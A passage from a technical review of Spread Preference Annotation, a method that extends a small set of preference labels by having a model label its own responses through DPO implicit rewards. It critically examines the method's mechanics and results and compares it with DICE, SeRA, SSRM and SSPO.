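If this is above 0.5, $y_1$ becomes the chosen response. Kim and colleagues call the method direct preference judgement because it computes the label from the model's probabilities instead of prompting the model for a written verdict. It scores each response separately, so the order of the responses cannot affect the label, unlike with a prompted judge.

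Here is one label with β = 0.1 and invented log-probabilities:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the policy | −120 | −98 |
| Log-probability under the SFT model | −125 | −97 |
| Log-ratio | +5 | −1 |
| Implicit reward | 0.5 | −0.1 |

The rewards differ by 0.6, and $\sigma(0.6)$ is about 0.65, so response 1 becomes the chosen response. But the policy is more than three billion times as likely to write response 2, whose log-probability is 22 higher.

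Raw probability is a poor guide to quality because many other things affect it. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so longer responses tend to have lower probabilities. If both responses averaged a log-probability of −2 per token, response 1 would have 60 tokens and response 2 would have 49, and length alone would explain the gap of 22. Stock phrases also raise a response's probability without making it better.

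The reference model removes these influences to the extent that they were present before preference training. The SFT model favoured response 2 by 28, and the policy favours it by only 22, so preference training has moved the policy 6 points towards response 1. The label is based on that movement. Without the reference model, the same formula would give $\sigma(-2.2)$, or a 10% chance that response 1 is better, and the label would favour response 2 instead. Labelling without a reference model gave the smallest improvement of the options Kim and colleagues compared.

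SPA uses the SFT model as the reference for labelling, although each round of DPO uses the previous policy. Splitting the log-ratio shows why the difference matters. In round 2 the policy $\pi_1$ does the labelling, and

$$\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}} = \log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0} + \log\frac{\pi_0}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}}.$$

The last term contains what the model learned from the seed data. If $\pi_0$ were the reference for labelling, that term would disappear, and the label would depend only on the changes from round 1, which came entirely from the model's own labels. With the SFT model as the reference, the seed data contributes to the labels in every round.

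### What self-labelling can add

Training a model on its own labels has a long history in image classification, where researchers call it self-training. *DeDPO* (2026) applies it to diffusion models, which generate images, and, like SPA, takes the labels from the implicit reward. Both methods assume that labels are scarce, so they avoid reward models trained on large preference datasets.

Because the judge and the learner are the same model, the new labels contain no outside information about which responses are better. Suppose, as an idealised case, that SPA drew each label at random using the policy's own probabilities, so that response 1 in the example won 65% of the time, and that DPO fitted these frequencies exactly. DPO measures change from the previous policy, so it would add a new gap of 0.6 to the existing gap of 0.6. The gap relative to the SFT model would then be 1.2, and the policy's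 preference for response 1 would rise to 77%. The gap would double in this way for every pair, which would have the same effect as halving β, the penalty for moving away from the SFT model.

SPA always labels the response with the higher preference probability under the model as preferred, so a 51% preference and a 99% preference produce the same label. Training on these labels strengthens the model's mistaken preferences along with its sound ones. Kim and colleagues list error accumulation and a large length bias among the method's limitations.

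The argument for SPA therefore depends on generalisation. The seed responses are off-policy for Mistral, so training on them may change little in what users see. The later rounds apply the preferences from the seed data to responses the policy writes itself, on 29 times as many prompts. This can improve the model without new judgements, provided the preferences carry over correctly.

### Softening doubtful labels

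Kim and colleagues expect some labels to be wrong because the new prompts differ from the seed prompts or because the policy has not learned the preferences well enough. *ROPO* (2024) points out that DPO can amplify such errors because it gives extra weight to pairs whose labels contradict the implicit reward.

SPA looks for wrong labels during training by computing the policy's current confidence in each one:

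$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_\theta(y_w) - \beta\,\ell_\theta(y_l)\big).$$

The log-ratios here compare the policy in training with its state at the start of the round. SPA flags a pair if its confidence falls in the lowest K%, with K = 10 in the experiments. To find the cut-off, it keeps the confidence values of the last 50 pairs, so the cut-off moves as training proceeds. A flagged pair then gets the loss

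$$-(1-\alpha)\log p - \alpha \log(1-p),$$

with α = 0.1, while all other pairs keep the ordinary DPO loss, $-\log p$. This is label smoothing. It treats the label as 90% right and 10% wrong.

Smoothing reduces how strongly a training step widens the gap between the chosen and the rejected response. For an ordinary pair, the strength is $1-p$. Differentiating the smoothed loss gives $(1-\alpha)-p$, which is lower by $\alpha$.

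| Confidence in the label | Ordinary loss | Smoothed loss | Ordinary push | Smoothed push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.12 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0 |

Smoothing reduces a pair's training update to zero at a confidence of 0.9 and would reverse it above that. Flagged pairs usually have much lower confidence, so smoothing only mildly weakens their updates. If the label on a pair with a confidence of 0.45 is wrong, the policy still trains towards the worse response, at about four fifths of the ordinary strength.

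The correction is also small overall, since moving 10% of the weight to the opposite label in the 10% of pairs that are flagged shifts only about 1% of the total weight. Other methods move more. *Conservative DPO*, which *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) describes as a weighted sum of the losses for the label and its reverse, smooths every pair equally. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested two later methods on data with 10% to 30% of the labels deliberately reversed. PLC-DPO moved about 11% of the weight and spread it evenly. The paper's own method moved only 3% to 5%, but 26% to 51% of that went to pairs with reversed labels. It matched PLC-DPO's performance, so a small correction can be enough if it reaches the right pairs.

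Low confidence doesn't reliably identify those pairs, because it can mean either that the label is wrong or that the two responses are about equally good. *ROPO* finds that DPO distinguishes wrong labels from right ones less well as the true preference approaches 50% and as the share of wrong labels grows. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a correction that varies by pair. If a label has an estimated 50% chance of being reversed, the pair has no influence on training, and above 50% the policy can train towards the opposite label. SPA's fixed α of 0.1 can neither remove a low-confidence pair's influence nor train the policy towards the opposite label.

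SPA is cautious about uncertain pairs because the policy labels them itself, and its labels on close pairs are little better than chance. This is consistent with the results of Yang and colleagues, who got better models by collecting labels on pairs with small margins, because their labels came from an outside judge and gave the policy new information.

### Why detection needs a warm-up

At the start of a round, the policy in training and its reference model are identical, so every log-ratio is zero and every pair has a confidence of exactly 0.5. This includes the pair from the worked example, whose preference was 0.65 at labelling time. Because all pairs are tied, there is no lowest 10% to flag. Soon afterwards, the differences in confidence are still tiny and depend mostly on the few pairs that the policy has already seen.

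Kim and colleagues therefore start the correction after 20% of the training steps, which in round 1 is 50 steps, or 1,600 pairs. By then the policy has moved in some general direction, and its confidence in a new pair shows whether that direction agrees with the label.

The policy trains on each pair only once per round, so when it first computes its confidence in a pair's label, it has not yet trained on that pair. Low confidence means that what it learned from the round's earlier pairs favors the opposite label. The check is therefore partly independent of the label, although the earlier pairs got their labels from the same source. The drawback of the warm-up is that the policy trains on the first fifth of each round's pairs without any correction.

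### De-coupled noise detection

The policy that checks the labels starts each round as the policy that assigned them, so both may make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues try to separate the two roles by estimating what a more strongly aligned model would prefer. They do this with logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token before turning them into probabilities. At each position they compute

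$$h = (1+\lambda)\,h_\theta - \lambda\,h_{\text{ref}},$$

where $h_\theta$ comes from the policy in training and $h_{\text{ref}}$ from its reference model. If training has raised a token's logit from 2.0 to 2.4, then λ = 0.5 gives 2.6, so the change grows by half. SPA uses the extrapolated model only to decide which pairs to flag. Training still applies the loss to the policy's own probabilities. The step needs no additional pass through either model, because DPO already computes both sets of logits.

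The formula comes from Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), who used it in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* to test different penalty strengths without retraining. They showed that the optimal policies for different values of β are mixtures of the reference model and a single aligned model. Weighting the aligned model's logits by $1+\lambda$ approximates the policy that a penalty of $\beta/(1+\lambda)$ would give. Text from their extrapolated model began to lose coherence when the weight reached 10. Kim and colleagues stay far below that, setting λ to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in the three rounds, and use the extrapolated model only to score existing text.

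It is worth working out what the extrapolation changes. Write $s$ for the prompt and the response so far. Turning the combined logits into probabilities gives each next token $v$ the log-probability

$$\log \tilde\pi(v \mid s) = (1+\lambda)\log\pi_\theta(v \mid s) - \lambda\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid s) - \log Z(s),$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to one:

$$Z(s) = \sum_v \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid s)\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid s)}\right]^{1+\lambda}.$$

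Subtract $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ from both sides and add up the results over all tokens of a response. Its new log-ratio is $(1+\lambda)\,\ell_\theta(y) - S(y)$, where $S(y)$ is the sum of the $\log Z$ terms along the response. If $m$ is the old margin between the chosen and the rejected response, the new margin is

$$\tilde m = (1+\lambda)\,m - \beta\,\big[S(y_w) - S(y_l)\big].$$

Multiplying every margin by $1+\lambda$ leaves their order unchanged, so the lowest 10% would contain the same pairs as before. Only the normalising terms $S$ can change which pairs SPA flags. Two invented pairs with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1 show how:

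| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin under the policy | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Margin times 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| $S$ for the chosen response, minus $S$ for the rejected one | 0 | 0.6 |
| New margin | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Pair B started with the larger margin and ends with the smaller one.

$\log Z$ is never negative. It is zero where the policy and the reference model agree on the next token's probabilities, and it grows as those probabilities diverge. If the reference model gives two possible tokens 50% each and the policy gives them 60% and 40%, $\log Z$ is 0.015 at λ = 0.5, and a response of 300 such tokens would lose 0.45 from its implicit reward. At λ = 1/8, as in round 3, it would lose less than 0.1. Longer responses have more $\log Z$ terms, so the extrapolation will tend to flag pairs with a long chosen response and a short rejected one, which may slightly reduce the method's length bias.

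In the exact mixture that Liu, Guo and colleagues derive, both responses to a prompt share one normalising constant, which cancels from the margin. A policy that fully matched the optimum for a weaker penalty would therefore flag the same pairs as the policy in training. If de-coupled detection improves the flagging, it does so because of the token-by-token approximation, not stronger alignment. The "de-coupling" is also limited, because both sets of logits come from models in the same chain of training. Kim and colleagues suggest going further with co-teaching, in which two separately trained networks each choose training examples for the other.

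### What the method assumes

SPA works only if the seed data represents the new prompts. Kim and colleagues had good reason to expect a match in their main experiment because they drew both from UltraFeedback. A team with 2,000 labelled pairs about customer service and 50,000 unlabelled prompts about programming could not assume this. The policy also could not learn from the seed data any preference that its pairs don't show, such as how much detail a programmer wants in an explanation of an error.

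The policy must also generalise correctly from the seed data. Lin and colleagues tested this by training implicit and explicit reward models on the same preference data. On new pairs from the same dataset, they were about equally accurate. When the prompts or responses came from other sources, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons, and the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

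The weakness also affected training. Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 2B, with DPO and then for two more rounds on its own responses. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 10.1% to 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward, and to 13.9% with labels from the explicit reward model. Kim and colleagues expect SPA's labeller to hold up better than a fixed reward model over several rounds, because it changes along with the policy. Updating the labeller can keep it suited to the policy's style, but does not correct a wrong preference learned from the seed data.

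*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the weakness to implicit rewards' dependence on the probabilities of particular tokens. Raising the reward for one response may therefore leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or even lower it. In tests with six models, implicit rewards did worse than explicit ones on paraphrased and translated responses but about as well or better on mathematics and code. This suggests that, for SPA, moving from the seed's responses to the policy's own wording may be riskier than changing the subject matter.

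Razin and colleagues also show that a model can recognise correct answers that it cannot generate. They trained a small model to recognise routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Its implicit reward picked the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, although the model never generated a correct route. SPA can make only limited use of this ability because both responses in each pair come from the policy. If both are poor, SPA still labels the better one as chosen.

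Finally, SPA needs unlabelled prompts. The main experiment used 29 for every seed pair, each in only one round. Prompts are cheaper than judgements, but in a specialised field, prompts that resemble the seed data may be scarce too.

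## What the Spread Preference Annotation experiments found

After three rounds of self-labelling that began with 2,000 labelled pairs, the Mistral 7B model had about twice the length-controlled win rate of the SFT model it started from. Kim and colleagues also compared SPA with DPO on the same 2,000 pairs, and with Zephyr, which trains the same base model by DPO on all of UltraFeedback. They retrained Zephyr from SPA's SFT model on the same cleaned version of the dataset.

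| Model | Labelled pairs | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0 | 7.58% | 4.72% | 6.34 |
| DPO on the seed data | 2,000 | 9.03% | 7.68% | 6.81 |
| SPA, three rounds | 2,000 | 15.39% | 21.13% | 6.94 |
| Zephyr | about 60,000 | 11.75% | 10.03% | 6.87 |

The paper's main claim, that 3.3% of the labels can beat the full set, comes from the last two rows. SPA is clearly ahead on AlpacaEval 2.0, but its lead on MT-Bench is only 0.07 points out of 10.

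### Does SPA really replace 58,000 labels?

SPA differs from Zephyr in both how it uses labels and where its training responses come from. Zephyr learned from responses that other models had written, while most of SPA's training pairs were the policy's own fresh responses. Some of SPA's lead may therefore come from on-policy data rather than from how it uses labels. Having GPT-4 label the same sampled responses would separate the two effects and show how much quality is lost by using self-labels.

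Zephyr is also an easy model to beat. Kim and colleagues trained a model with DPO on 10% of the labels, about 6,000 pairs, and it reached a length-controlled win rate of 11.37%. Zephyr, trained on ten times as many labels, scored only 0.38 points higher. The other 90% of the labels added very little under these recipes, so doing without them is less impressive than it sounds.

SPA saves labels, but it used about as many prompts as Zephyr did. The labels it saved were also cheap, because they were GPT-4 ratings. At the prices Raghavendra and colleagues give, 58,000 comparisons would cost about $64 with GPT-4o and $39,000 with human annotators. SPA would therefore save much more money by replacing human labels, which the experiment didn't use. GPT-4 models also judged both benchmarks, so the results show how well SPA spreads a small sample of GPT-4's preferences, as measured by GPT-4. Zephyr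 had the same advantage, so this doesn't make the comparison unfair, but the results don't show how well SPA would spread people's preferences.

### Comparing the judges

Kim and colleagues ran the same cycle of sampling and training with two other judges. One was PairRM, which was trained on about 500,000 preference pairs, including UltraFeedback. The other was a prompted language model, made by fine-tuning the SFT model on the 2,000 seed pairs, rewritten as multiple-choice questions about which response is more helpful, honest and harmless.

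| Judge | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward (SPA) | 15.39% | 21.13% | 6.94 |
| Implicit reward, no noise handling | 14.41% | 19.91% | 6.86 |
| PairRM | 11.87% | 9.46% | 6.98 |
| Prompted model | 9.28% | 9.18% | 6.67 |

The second row gives the fairer comparison because neither it nor the runs with other judges included noise handling. In that row, the implicit reward scores 2.5 points higher than PairRM on length-controlled win rate and 0.12 lower on MT-Bench.

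The prompted model did poorly although it used the same seed labels as SPA. Unlike SPA's judge, it stayed fixed between rounds, so Kim and colleagues tried building the round 2 judge from the latest policy. That raised the length-controlled win rate only from 9.49% to 9.74%. How SPA derives preferences from the model therefore seems to matter more than updating the judge.

For a cleaner test, they took one model after round 1 and trained it for one more round, changing only how they labelled the pairs:

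| Labels for round 2 | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.57% | 11.89% |
| Implicit reward, SFT model as reference | 15.08% | 19.56% |
| Implicit reward, previous policy as reference | 13.73% | 17.66% |
| PairRM | 13.57% | 13.72% |
| Log-probability, no reference model | 12.83% | 12.35% |

The choice of reference model matters about as much as the choice between SPA and PairRM. SPA's lead over PairRM in length-controlled win rate almost disappears when the previous policy is the reference.

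Kim and colleagues suspect that PairRM falls behind because it stays fixed while the policy changes. As support, they note that the two judges gave similar results after round 1 and that the gap opened in round 2. This evidence is indirect because they compare the trained models, not the accuracy of the labels. Answer length could also explain the gap. In the test above, SPA leads PairRM by 5.8 points on raw win rate but by only 1.5 after the length correction, so much of the raw lead probably comes from longer answers.

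Two later papers found the same pattern. *Instruction Quality Matters* (Lee, Lee and Chang, 2026) repeated the recipe on a Llama 3 8B SFT model, with the same share of labels and the same three batch sizes. SPA beat PairRM by 11.1 points on raw win rate (22.89% to 11.78%) but by only 1.6 points on length-controlled win rate (21.52% to 19.92%). *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) used Mistral again, with 10,000 labelled pairs, four rounds of 5,000 prompts and no noise handling. SPA's length-controlled win rate was 14.23%, compared with 13.13% for PairRM, and its answers averaged 2,412 characters, compared with 1,709. The second paper shares three authors with the SPA paper, so only the Llama result is independent.

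PairRM may also be a poor stand-in for reward models in general. Over two thirds of its training pairs came from two older datasets, one for summarization and one of assistant dialogue. Lin and colleagues got better results with an explicit reward model, so SPA may not beat one that a team trains on data close to its own prompts.

### How much the seed data matters

The next table shows length-controlled win rates for four seed sizes, with two rounds of SPA.

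| Share of UltraFeedback labels | Approximate pairs | DPO on the seed | SPA, two rounds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 500 | 7.85% | 10.36% | 2.5 |
| 1.7% | 1,000 | 7.68% | 12.36% | 4.7 |
| 3.3% | 2,000 | 9.03% | 16.23% | 7.2 |
| 10% | 6,000 | 11.37% | 18.52% | 7.2 |

Self-labelling helped at every seed size, but much less when the seed was very small. With 500 pairs, DPO had barely improved on the SFT model's 7.58%, so the policy had learned few preferences to spread. Going from 500 to 2,000 labels added 5.9 points to the SPA result, and another 4,000 labels added 2.3. A team that can afford a few thousand more labels would still benefit from them.

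The choice of seed pairs also affects the results. Kim and colleagues drew three different seeds of 2,000 pairs and ran two rounds from each. The raw win rates were almost identical, between 19.74% and 20.06%, but the length-controlled rates were 16.23%, 13.77% and 16.38%. This 2.6-point range is larger than several of the differences that Kim and colleagues treat as improvements.

They argue that SPA's lead is safe anyway, because the lower end of its confidence interval, 13.36%, is above the strongest baseline's 11.98%. However, 13.36 is exactly the mean of the three runs (15.46) minus their variance (2.10), which is not a confidence limit. With only three runs, a standard 95% interval would be wide, from about 11.8% to 19.1%, and would include the baseline. Still, it is reassuring that even the worst run beat the baseline by 1.8 points.

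SPA can also run without any initial preference labels. Kim and colleagues tested this with Mistral 7B Instruct as the starting policy and its base model, which had no instruction tuning, as the reference. The implicit reward then measures how much instruction tuning raised the probability of a response. The length-controlled win rate rose from 10.14% to 11.59%, the raw rate from 6.31% to 9.79%, and the MT-Bench score from 6.78 to 7.12. These gains are modest, and they depend on labels derived from the demonstrations that Mistral's developers used for instruction tuning.

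### What the noise handling adds

Most of the improvement comes from self-labelling. Sampling and labelling with the implicit reward, without correcting for noise, raised the length-controlled win rate from 9.03% to 14.41%, 85% of the full method's gain over DPO on the seed data.

| Version of SPA after three rounds | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-labelling only | 14.41% | 19.91% | 6.86 |
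| With label smoothing | 14.70% | 19.94% | 7.09 |
| With smoothing and de-coupled detection | 15.39% | 21.13% | 6.94 |

Smoothing the doubtful labels made almost no difference on AlpacaEval 2.0. De-coupled detection then added 0.7 points to the length-controlled win rate and 1.2 to the raw rate, but the MT-Bench score fell. Kim and colleagues call the noise handling a crucial factor, which is hard to support with gains this small. With 805 instructions, a raw win rate of about 20% has a sampling error of up to 1.4 points, not counting variation between training runs. Their plot of MT-Bench scores by round shows SPA overtaking PairRM, but it uses the version without de-coupled detection, and the full method doesn't overtake PairRM.

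The Llama 3 replication is a further reason to doubt that the noise handling helps. Lee and colleagues report a higher length-controlled win rate without it (24.62% against 21.52%) and a higher MT-Bench score (5.68 against 5.48). With it, the raw win rate was higher (22.89% against 18.40%), as was the win rate on the Evol-Instruct benchmark (55.0% against 52.3%). The split between the raw and length-controlled rates suggests that the noise handling led to longer answers, although the log Z terms of the extrapolation should, if anything, favour shorter ones. A team trying SPA could reasonably start without the noise handling and add it only if its own tests show a benefit.

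### Longer answers and the third round

SPA's answers grew longer in each round for which Kim and colleagues report lengths.

| Stage | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average answer, characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7.58% | 4.72% | 901 |
| DPO on the seed data | 9.03% | 7.68% | 1,802 |
| SPA, round 1 | 11.88% | 12.95% | 2,150 |
| SPA, round 2 | 16.23% | 19.94% | 2,749 |
| SPA, round 3 | 15.39% | 21.13% | not reported |
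| Zephyr | 11.75% | 10.03% | 1,552 |

In round 3 the raw win rate rose by 1.2 points while the length-controlled rate fell by 0.8, a drop small enough to be chance. The raw rate rose steadily relative to the length-controlled one, from 2.9 points below it for the SFT model to 5.7 points above it after round 3, so the answers probably kept getting longer. The last 30,000 prompts, more than half of the total, brought no visible gain beyond what longer answers would explain. Kim and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that they saw improvement only up to round 2, and they stopped at two rounds for the larger models.

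After round 2, the test answers were about 2,700 characters long, even though sampled responses were capped at 300 tokens, or roughly 900 characters by the paper's estimate. The cap may even have made the answers longer, because a response that reaches it breaks off without an ending, and a model that trains on many such responses gets little practice at stopping.

Longer answers don't explain all of the improvement, since the length-controlled win rate also rose strongly over the first two rounds. To test whether they could limit the growth in length, Kim and colleagues subtracted a penalty proportional to length from the implicit reward before choosing the label. After two rounds, the average answer was 2,448 characters, 11% shorter than without the penalty but still much longer than Zephyr's. The length-controlled win rate was 14.46%, compared with 16.23% without the penalty.

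Longer answers also leave more room for mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, the models answer the question of who Larry Page is. The SFT model wrote one paragraph and correctly said that he studied at the University of Michigan. The SPA model wrote four paragraphs and wrongly said that he earned his first degree at Stanford and took over Alphabet in 2019, the year he left the job. Kim and colleagues present the SPA answers as more detailed and informative. One example can't show how common such errors are, but neither benchmark checks biographical facts against a source, so a judge could easily reward the extra detail even if it is wrong.

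On MT-Bench, SPA raised scores in most categories, but coding scores barely changed and mathematics scores fell. Kim and colleagues say that other alignment methods often show the same pattern and suggest that these subjects may need different training. MT-Bench has only ten questions per category, so the drop in mathematics is weak evidence by itself that SPA harms performance. Still, nothing in SPA checks whether an answer is correct, so there is little reason to expect it to help there.

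Repeated training may also reduce honesty and harmlessness. Kim, Yoon and colleagues tested the implicit reward on pairs with human labels for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They used the seed-trained model as the reference, so the test measured what the policy learned in the later rounds. Over four rounds, agreement with the human labels fell markedly on honesty and harmlessness, both for SPA and for training with PairRM's labels. The cause therefore seems to be repeated training on a single overall preference, regardless of which judge supplies it.

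### Other models

Kim and colleagues also tried SPA on three other models, again with 3.3% of the labels. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate, then the raw win rate.

| Model | Rounds | Before preference training in the experiment | DPO on the seed | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, 2.7B | 1 | 5.88% / 3.78% | 7.02% / 5.67% | 9.10% / 9.43% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 2 | 21.40% / 21.71% | 24.17% / 25.39% | 25.03% / 34.84% |
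| Phi-3 14B Instruct | 2 | 26.51% / 21.41% | 27.70% / 22.12% | 28.77% / 24.14% |

SPA improved all three, but by much less than it improved Mistral. For Llama 3, self-labelling raised the raw win rate by 9.5 points but the length-controlled win rate by only 0.9. The number of rounds also differs between models because Kim and colleagues chose it after seeing where the improvement stopped, which makes the results somewhat optimistic. A team without its own test set couldn't choose the number of rounds this way.

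The absolute scores for Llama 3 may not be easy to reproduce. *Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a length-controlled win rate of 21.85% for SPA on the same model, and a raw rate of 24.95%, which is almost 10 points below the original paper's. These figures appear to come from a new run, and the paper promotes a competing method. Its DPO baseline is also lower, at 20.61%, so SPA's length-controlled gain over DPO is about as small as in the original paper.

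SPA seems to help less when the model is already more aligned. Lee and colleagues started from a lightly tuned version of Llama 3 8B, and SPA raised its length-controlled win rate to 21.52%, 9.2 points above DPO on the seed. That is almost exactly the win rate that Llama 3 8B Instruct, the developer's own tuned version, had before Kim and colleagues began to train it. Self-labelling hardly improved the Instruct model further in these experiments.

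The evidence for SPA comes from old and fairly weak models. Mistral 7B and Phi-2 date from 2023, Llama 3 and Phi-3 from 2024, and the benchmarks from the same two years. Researchers still compare new methods with SPA, but on the same generation of models. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025), for example, gives SPA 1% of the labels and uses Phi-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3. The August 2026 replication also used Llama 3 8B, so these papers leave SPA's value for current models untested.

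## Other methods that extend a small labelled set

SPA samples two responses to each prompt and labels them with the policy's implicit reward. Other methods also avoid paying for new labels, but they differ from SPA in the judge, the number of samples or the source of the responses. Most of their experiments start from far more than SPA's 2,000 labels, so their results are better evidence of the quality of the added labels than of how much a small set can be extended.

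### Models that grade their own answers

Yuan and colleagues proposed the earlier method, the self-rewarding language model, in 2024. They fine-tune a model on ordinary instructions and on examples of evaluation. They then prompt it to judge its own answers to new prompts, turn the judgements into preference pairs, train the model on these pairs with DPO, and repeat the cycle.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, compared a prompted self-judge of this kind with their own method, DICE. They started from two models already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, and trained each for two rounds on 9,600 pairs. They also tried repeating DPO on about 10,000 of the old labelled pairs. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

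| Training | Zephyr 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.69% | 18.20% |
| More DPO on old pairs, rounds 1 and 2 | 13.40%, 4.96% | 20.22%, 21.04% |
| Prompted self-judge, rounds 1 and 2 | 15.36%, 14.14% | 20.30%, 21.80% |
| DICE, rounds 1 and 2 | 19.03%, 20.71% | 25.08%, 27.55% |

With the prompted self-judge, Zephyr got worse in the second round, while Llama kept improving, but much less than with DICE. Chen and colleagues suspect that Llama gained little because the judge's 0-to-5 scores are too coarse to separate fairly good answers. They saw no steady improvement beyond three rounds with DICE, and they report the same limit for Yuan and colleagues' method.

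### Correcting for length and replaying labelled pairs

DICE labels responses with the implicit reward, as SPA does, but it samples 16 responses per prompt and pairs the highest-scoring one with the lowest. It also subtracts a penalty for length:

$$r_{\text{LR}}(x,y) = \beta\,\ell_\theta(y) - \alpha\,|y|,$$

where $\ell_\theta(y)$ is again the log-ratio of the response and $|y|$ is its number of characters. Suppose an answer of 1,800 characters has an implicit reward of 40 and one of 900 characters has 25. With α = 0.023, the penalties are 41.4 and 20.7. The corrected rewards are −1.4 and 4.3, so the shorter answer now ranks higher.

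Choosing α requires no labels and no extra training. The method uses random search to look for the value at which chosen and rejected responses have the same average length. In Zephyr's first round, α = 0.023 cut the average difference from 1,031 characters to −21, though the longer response can still be the chosen one in an individual pair.

DICE then mixes the new pairs with labelled pairs from the original dataset, a technique called experience replay. Replay matters more for DICE than it would for SPA, because DICE uses the previous policy rather than the SFT model as the reference for labelling. From the second round on, its labels therefore don't reflect what the model learned in its initial preference training.

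DICE also raised Llama's score on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical queries, from 22.3% to 39.1%. But Chen and colleagues chose β for every method based on its AlpacaEval 2.0 results, so all the scores in the table are somewhat optimistic.

DICE's test of label accuracy seems to contradict Lin and colleagues, who found explicit reward models more reliable on unfamiliar data. On 500 pairs of Zephyr's own responses, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a reward model trained on the same labels and 65.6% for one trained on 555,000 pairs. However, the test favours the implicit reward because the pairs came from DICE's own dataset. That dataset pairs the responses that the length-corrected implicit reward scores furthest apart, and scorers tend to be more accurate on pairs they score far apart.

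### Keeping the pairs with the widest margins

*SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal et al., 2024) also samples several responses and pairs the one with the highest implicit reward with the one with the lowest. If four responses have log-ratios of +2, −2, +6 and −3, SPA would have drawn only two of them, perhaps the first two, with a margin of 4. SeRA pairs +6 with −3, for a margin of 9. With β = 0.1, the wider margin raises the probability the policy assigns to the label from 60% to 71%.

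SeRA then ranks the new pairs by margin and keeps the top ones. It filters the original labelled pairs in the same way, computing each margin as the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's. A negative margin means that the policy's ranking of the two responses is the opposite of the recorded label. In the standard setting, each later round's data is 70% original pairs and 30% generated pairs.

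Discarding pairs with low margins removes some wrong labels, but also some correct ones that the policy has yet to learn. Ko and colleagues tested this trade-off by reversing 20% or 40% of UltraFeedback's labels. SeRA beat the alternatives, including versions of DPO designed for noisy labels, on most benchmarks. In a test without added noise, filtering by margin produced a model whose implicit reward depended less on answer length.

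Yang and colleagues did better with small margins, but an outside judge labelled their pairs, so their result is consistent with the success of wide margins here.

The main experiment used all of UltraFeedback's pairs and compared SeRA with DPO repeated on those pairs using an updated reference model. Claude 3 judged the answers to a set of general instructions against those of the SFT model. SeRA raised the win rate from 64.5% to 74.2% for TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and from 63.2% to 70.7% for Pythia (2.8 billion), but lowered it from 89.0% to 86.9% for Mistral 7B. A version with many more generated pairs reached 92.7% on Mistral, but it trained on 2.7 times as much data per round, so the gain may come partly from the extra training.

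### Labelling responses that already exist

Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling (SSRM), which He and colleagues published in 2024, extends a small labelled set with response pairs that nobody has judged. According to *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, SSRM trains a reward model on the labelled set and uses it to predict the better response in each unlabelled pair. It adds the pairs whose predictions have a confidence above a set threshold to the training data, retrains the reward model and repeats. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a threshold of 0.8 requires the reward model's scores for the two responses to differ by at least 1.39.

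Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization (SSPO), which appeared in November 2025, needs only one response per prompt. It can therefore use ordinary fine-tuning datasets, and it generates nothing during training. Its reward is the average log-probability per token, multiplied by β, with no reference model:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Here $|y|$ counts tokens. SSPO estimates how these rewards are distributed among the chosen and the rejected responses of the labelled pairs, and sets a threshold δ that minimises the expected number of misclassified responses. Unpaired responses above the threshold count as good and those below it as bad, and training pushes their rewards further from the threshold. The total loss is

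$$\mathcal{L} = \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{paired}} + (1-\gamma)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{unpaired}}.$$

The weight γ starts at 1, so training begins with only the labelled pairs. It then decays towards the labelled pairs' share of the data, which is 2.9% for 611 labelled pairs and 20,786 unpaired responses.

Suppose the chosen responses have an average reward of −1.0 and the rejected ones −1.4, each with a standard deviation of 0.4. If both follow a bell curve, the best threshold is −1.2, which misclassifies 31% of each group. The paper proves that, under demanding conditions, a threshold can separate all the chosen responses from all the rejected ones with high probability. For 611 pairs, a 95% probability and equal spreads, the theorem requires the averages to be about nine standard deviations apart, compared with one in this example.

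Using a single threshold also assumes that rewards are comparable across prompts. Any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt cancels out when two responses to that prompt are compared, but not when a single response is scored against a threshold. A routine answer to a predictable question may therefore pass more easily than a good answer to an unusual one.

### How SSPO compares with SPA

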